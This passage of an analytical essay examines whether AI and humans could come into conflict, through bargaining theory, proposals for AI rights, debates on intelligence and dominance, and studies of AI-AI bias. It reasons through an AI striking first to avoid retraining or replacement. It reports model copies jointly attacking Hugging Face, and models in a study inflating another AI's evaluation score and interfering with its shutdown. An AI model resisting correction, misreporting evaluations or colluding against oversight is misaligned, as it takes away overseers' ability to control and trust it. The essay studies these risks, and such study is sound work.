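One of Fearon's explanations for how two rational sides could miss such a deal is private information. Suppose humans think there is a 10 percent chance that the AI is secretly stronger and would win 60 percent of the time. A strong AI would accept no less than 50 percent of what is at stake. If humans offer 50, they keep 50 for certain. If they offer only 20, a weak AI accepts and a strong one fights, but humans keep 75 on average. They therefore make the low offer and accept a one in ten chance of war. A strong AI could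 say that it is strong, but a weak one would say so too. The strong AI could prove its strength by revealing how it would win, but then people might find a defense.

Another explanation is that neither side can commit to keeping a promise, which matters most when power is shifting. Suppose the AI has a 30 percent chance of winning now but 70 percent from next year on. It will then expect 60 a year from a fight, so humans will be able to keep at most 40. Without a fight, humans could get at most 100 this year and 40 in each of the next nine, or 460 over ten years. If they fight now, they can expect 60 a year, or 600. The AI would gladly promise not to use its future strength, but nobody could enforce that promise.

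The same reasoning could lead an AI to strike first. If it expects its developers to retrain it or replace it with a model that is easier to control, its position is getting worse, and it would have to trust any promise they made to leave it alone. Fast progress in AI makes both problems more serious, because power shifts quickly and neither side has much experience of what the other can do.

### Rights as a reason to keep the peace

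In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AIs with goals of their own should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. They think these rights could help prevent conflict. Today an AI cannot own anything, and people may switch it off or retrain it whenever they like. If it has goals that humans would not approve of, it has little to lose by attacking, and humans who know this have a reason to attack first.

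They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two sides each act sensibly but both end up worse off than they could have been. The numbers below are only illustrative. In each pair, the first is what humans get and the second is what the AI gets.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans do better by attacking whatever the AI does. Attacking gets them 5 instead of 3 if the AI doesn't attack, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. The same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if neither had attacked.

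Suppose the AI can own what it earns and enforce its contracts. The two sides can then trade for years, which adds 4 to each side's payoff from peace. If both keep the peace, each gets 7, which is more than the 5 it would get by attacking. War is still possible, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. But each side should now keep the peace as long as it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will.

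Salib and Goldstein don't think a right to kind treatment would be enough. People would lose little by breaking such a promise, and the AI would know it. Trade gives humans a selfish reason to respect the AI's rights, and many small deals let each side find out whether the other keeps its word. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve anything.

The argument is weakest when the AI gets much stronger. If attacking were worth 8 to the AI instead of 5, it would attack even a peaceful partner. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. But that principle assumes that both parties will still be there to trade. If a person's work is worth $5 a day to an AI, and the land and energy that keep the person alive are worth $50, the AI would gain more by taking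 the land and energy than by trading.

Rights could also speed up the shift in power that makes promises hard to keep. An AI that can own property can save and invest, like Carlsmith's imaginary paperclip sect. Humans who expected the shift might want to cancel the rights while they still could, and the AI would have to plan for that.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI locked away the model that was mainly responsible. If developers can retrain or lock away an AI whenever they choose, it can't count on keeping what it owns. But requiring them to go to court first would take away some of their best protection against an AI that turns out to be dangerous. A compromise might allow emergency shutdowns and compensate the AI for mistaken ones, but an AI would care about the money only if it expected to be switched on again.

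It is also unclear who would sign the contract. Hundreds of copies of the same model took part in the attack, most for no more than a few days, and some gave up their own chances to help the rest. A fine would have no effect on an agent that had already finished running. Rights might work for an AI that lasted, remembered its agreements and had plans that money could advance.

The goal of the agents at OpenAI was to pass a test, and people could offer them only a passing score in trade. For agents like these, changing what they are rewarded for in training looks more promising than negotiating. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them.

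## Does greater intelligence make a species dominant?

According to the second species argument, an AI more intelligent than humans would win a conflict with them, as humans won against gorillas. Among other animals, though, intelligence is a poor guide to which species displaces another. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to have dominated them. Agüera y Arcas and three other AI researchers point out that a less intelligent form of life can even destroy a more intelligent one. In their example, plants spread rapidly in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, and may have helped cause a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere.

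This refutes any general law that the most intelligent species becomes dominant, but it isn't reassuring. If plants could wipe out animals without any intelligence, an AI might displace people without being more intelligent than they are.

### What put humans in charge

The case that superintelligence is dangerous rests mainly on the example of our own species. One explanation of our success is that each human is cleverer than any other animal. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), that humans dominate mostly because they learn from one another and so, over many generations, build up skills that nobody could invent alone.

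Henrich cites tests that Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans in 2007. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity, and cause and effect, but far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Human adults would have beaten the apes at everything, but Henrich thinks much of that advantage comes from what other people have taught them.

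He also writes about Sir John Franklin, who took two British naval ships to look for the Northwest Passage in 1845. Ice trapped them near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had long raised children. The sailors were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, but they had not inherited the knowledge of how to hunt seals through the ice and sew warm clothes from skins.

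Henrich explains the logic with two imaginary peoples. A Genius has a 10 percent chance of thinking of a certain invention in a lifetime, but has only one friend to learn from. A Butterfly has a 0.1 percent chance and ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention has a 50 percent chance of learning it from that friend. If p is the share of people who have the invention once things settle down, then

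Geniuses: p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5p, so p ≈ 18%

Butterflies: p = 0.001 + 0.999 × [1 − (1 − 0.5p)¹⁰], so p ≈ 99.9%

The Butterflies are a hundred times worse at inventing things, but nearly all of them end up with the invention.

Individual intelligence still matters. A chimpanzee with ten friends doesn't build a kayak, partly because it lacks mental abilities needed to learn from others. A large enough advantage in invention can also make up for having few friends. If a Genius had a 90 percent chance of thinking of the invention, about 95 percent of Geniuses would have it.

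### The Neanderthals

The evidence that our ancestors outwitted the Neanderthals is weak, although Bostrom's remark that the Neanderthals failed to switch humanity off suggests as much. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, and they disappeared around 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans began to spread across Europe. In 2014 the archaeologists Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed the usual claims that Neanderthals had worse weapons, narrower diets or less capacity for symbols and language, and found that the archaeological record did not support them.

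Neanderthals may have died out simply because there were too few of them. Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated small Neanderthal populations in 2019 and found that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and bad luck could have been enough to cause their extinction, even if they were as able as modern humans and never competed with them. In 2024 Ludovic Slimak and colleagues described the remains of a late Neanderthal from southern France whose small community had apparently not mixed with other Neanderthals for about 50,000 years, even though some lived nearby. Modern humans also had children with Neanderthals, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

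Some researchers still suspect a difference in the brain. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern human version of the gene TKTL1 produces more neurons in the developing cortex than the Neanderthal version does. Critics replied that some people alive today carry the Neanderthal version. We can't test Neanderthals' intelligence directly, so the question may stay open. But their disappearance is at least as good an example of a large, well-connected population replacing a small, scattered one as it is of a more intelligent species replacing a less intelligent one.

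### Which explanation carries over to AI

If humans became dominant through individual intelligence, their history is a reason to worry about AIs that are individually cleverer than people. But if culture and numbers were responsible, AIs might become dangerous sooner, because they don't have to be cleverer than people to share what they learn more quickly. A person needs years to teach someone a profession, whereas a company can copy a trained model in minutes. AIs can also form large teams. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week (Cotra, 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*).

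Henrich's explanation therefore fits AI at least as well as the one based on individual intelligence, but it also gives people some hope. AIs learned most of what they know from humans, and humans can also learn from AIs. As long as knowledge moves freely in both directions, humans and AIs share one culture, and both benefit from each discovery. People would lose that benefit if AIs shared their discoveries only with one another, or if people could no longer understand those discoveries.

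### LeCun and the apex species

Yann LeCun thinks the argument that superintelligence is dangerous wrongly treats intelligence and dominance as the same thing. In a 2023 post he called this "the main fallacy of the whole debate" and predicted that humans would remain the "apex species", meaning the one that sets the agenda, even when machines became more intelligent. He pointed out that the smartest people are not usually in charge. In his view, some people want to dominate others because humans evolved as social animals with a hierarchy, like chimpanzees, baboons and wolves, whereas orangutans are clever but live mostly alone and have no such drive. LeCun wants engineers to make AI resemble a brilliant member of a politician's staff who doesn't want the politician's job.

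LeCun is probably right that a desire to dominate doesn't come automatically with intelligence. But orangutans are a poor example because, like gorillas, they have lost much of their forest to people who wanted the land and had no urge to dominate them. Instrumental convergence could give an AI a similar reason to take control from us. To rule this out, LeCun has to show that AIs will not want things that people need, or that they will give way to people when they do. He expects engineers to design AIs this way. They may succeed, but then people would be safe because the engineers had solved the alignment problem.

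The comparison with staff is also less comforting than it sounds. When Joseph Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, his colleagues regarded the job as largely administrative, but he used its control over appointments to make himself dictator. Most officials never try anything like this. Some have no wish to, but officials also have to reckon with courts, elections and colleagues who are about as clever as they are, and a superintelligent assistant might not have to.

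### Whether intelligence can be ranked

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that nobody can rank all minds from least to most intelligent without making arbitrary choices. Both sides of this dispute talk as if such a ranking existed when they describe AI becoming "more intelligent" than humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds that work like ours "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence," which may do far better than any human at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. An image classifier, for example, might outperform people on difficult pictures and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. People also make odd mistakes, such as falling for optical illusions, but they don't conclude from this that they lack general intelligence.

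The difficulty shows up in Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which adds up how well an agent π does in each environment μ, after multiplying each result V by a weight w:

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ · V_μ^π

Suppose there are only two environments, and we score a person and an AI from 0 to 1 in each:

| | Proving theorems | Running a field hospital | Total with equal weights | Total if the hospital counts three times as much |
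|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.9 | 0.4 | **0.65** | 0.525 |
| Person | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | **0.675** |

The AI is more intelligent than the agent it is compared with under one set of weights and less intelligent under the other, though neither agent has changed. The ranking would be the same under any weights only if one agent did better in both environments.

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, think that a disagreement about what intelligence is underlies much of the argument over AI. Intelligence realists believe that intelligence is a single capacity, that science can discover how it works, and that different systems have more or less of it. Intelligence pluralists believe that there are many kinds, each of which makes sense only in its own setting. For example, a desert ant finds its way home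 by tracking how far and in what direction it has walked. This works very well on open ground but would work badly in a forest, so a pluralist sees no point in asking whether the ant is a better navigator than a bird that remembers landmarks.

According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists tend to worry about a superintelligence with general abilities and unified goals, while pluralists tend to worry about separate harms in particular areas, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, misinformation and lost jobs.

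Pluralism is a good reason to distrust the picture of gorillas, humans and AI on a ladder of intelligence. It is a weaker reason to think AI can't take control, because taking control doesn't require greater intelligence overall. A calculator, as AI Impacts says, is better than any human at sums and dominates nobody. Arithmetic alone doesn't give anyone power, but planning, persuasion, breaking into computers and designing weapons can. An AI that was superhuman at those four could be extremely dangerous even if it couldn't do other things people can, such as folding a shirt. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the word "intelligence" stops being useful if it covers every successful way of coping with an environment, and they suggest that pluralists look at other properties, including how dangerous one agent is to others.

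An AI with uneven abilities might still need people for whatever it does badly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect humans to keep some advantages over machines as long as the two are built differently. How much this protects people depends on whether an AI would need any of those human abilities to take control, and on whether the people who have them would refuse to help.

### How AI differs from a species

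Even if intelligence did explain why humans dominate other animals, AI might be too unlike a species for the comparison to hold. People design and train it, copy it instead of breeding it, supply everything it runs on, and own it through competing companies.

The most important of these differences is probably that people design AI, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans would be like. Dogs are a more hopeful comparison, because people bred them from wolves over thousands of years by keeping the ones that suited them, and most dogs are now safe around children. But breeders could see what they were getting, and they were always much cleverer than the dogs. AI developers have to judge motives that an AI may be able to hide, and they increasingly use AI to help train its successors. Designing AI gives people an enormous advantage only if they know how to use it. In an interview with Gizmodo,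 the safety researcher Alex Mallen described the Hugging Face attack as "a demonstration of our current failure to control AIs."

Copies of an AI are more alike than members of a species usually are, but they won't necessarily be more united. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection favors helping a relative when rb > c, where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely they are related. Since r is one half for full siblings and 1 for identical copies, an animal should help a perfect copy of itself whenever the copy gains more than the animal loses. But the rule describes what selection produces over many generations, and AIs have no such history. Copies of a model may not even have the same goal. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes one copy of Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul and another that wants the same flight to go to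 Copenhagen. They might cooperate, or each might fight for its own itinerary.

AI's dependence on human industry protects people until robots can do the work. But it only gives an AI a reason to keep people alive and working, not to let them decide anything. Dairy farmers depend on their cows and look after them, but the farmers make the decisions. Gradual disempowerment could leave people in much the same position as the cows.

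Ownership by competing firms should make it harder for AIs to act together, and each company has a reason to expose what a rival's AI does wrong. But competing companies may also hurry to deploy systems they don't fully control, as Hendrycks fears, and competition divides humans as well as AIs. When Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec capital in 1521, most of his army came from local peoples who hated the Aztecs. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they defeated, and many of their local allies soon lost their own independence. An AI might likewise find human allies who thought they were using it against a competitor.

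### Whether AIs take one another's side

AIs would be more like a rival species if they favored one another over humans. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested this in a study published in the journal PNAS. They took 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models write a new description of each. Then they showed models the human description and the AI one and asked which product, paper or film they would recommend. They asked every question twice with the order reversed, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. They also asked people to choose, without saying who had written what. These are the results for descriptions by GPT-4:

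| | Models chose the AI's description | People chose the AI's description |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

If the AI descriptions were better, people should have preferred them about as often as the models did. The gap between people and models is so large for products that quality is unlikely to explain it. But only 13 people took part, all research assistants, and they could say they had no preference. The models are also old now, and the gap disappeared for film summaries written by GPT-3.5.

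A bias like this could harm people. If companies use AI to choose suppliers, people who can't afford an AI to write for them may lose business, and Laurito and colleagues warn that AI agents might eventually push humans to the margins of the economy. But nobody told the models which text came from an AI, so they may only have favored a familiar style. The University of Maryland (2026) reports that a hiring study by Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found that models tend to prefer résumés they wrote themselves. This also suggests that the bias isn't solidarity among AIs, since a model that prefers its own writing to another model's is not favoring AIs as a class.

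Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong one. The models went along with the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when the participants had no label, 17.4 percent when they were labeled as AI assistants, and 11.8 percent when they were labeled as humans. The difference between the human label and no label was not significant.

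The models seem to have picked up a general human habit of siding with whatever group they are in, rather than a particular loyalty to other AIs. When Soffer and colleagues told a model that it belonged to Group Blue, a meaningless label, it followed a wrong Blue majority 16.4 percent of the time and a wrong Green majority 4.2 percent of the time. That difference was more than twice as large as the difference between AIs and humans. Most of the effect went away when the models reasoned before answering.

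Some models have gone further and protected other AIs from being shut down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models jobs, such as evaluating another AI, that would lead to the other AI's shutdown if done honestly. All eight sometimes protected the other AI without being told to, for example by giving it a better score than it deserved or interfering with the shutdown. They did so more often for an AI that had cooperated with them, in up to 99 percent of trials. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models behaved this way.

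A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), confirmed that models protect another AI from shutdown, but ruled out loyalty to their own kind as the explanation, at least for the four models it compared. When the AI was replaced with a human employee who would lose their job, the models protected the human about as much. They may be applying a general idea that one shouldn't harm a colleague, which they could have learned from human writing or from safety training. That motive is much less frightening than loyalty to other AIs, but the behavior is still a problem for any company that uses one AI to check another.

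There is little evidence so far that AIs see themselves as one side and humans as the other. But they could still come to share an interest without any loyalty to each other. Rival smugglers would all like a weaker coast guard, even if they would rob one another. Similarly, if AIs had lasting goals of their own, most of them might benefit from weaker human oversight, whatever those goals were. A smuggler can also gain by informing on the others, and developers could try to reward AIs for reporting other AIs. AIs do not yet do this reliably, since none of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alert a human.
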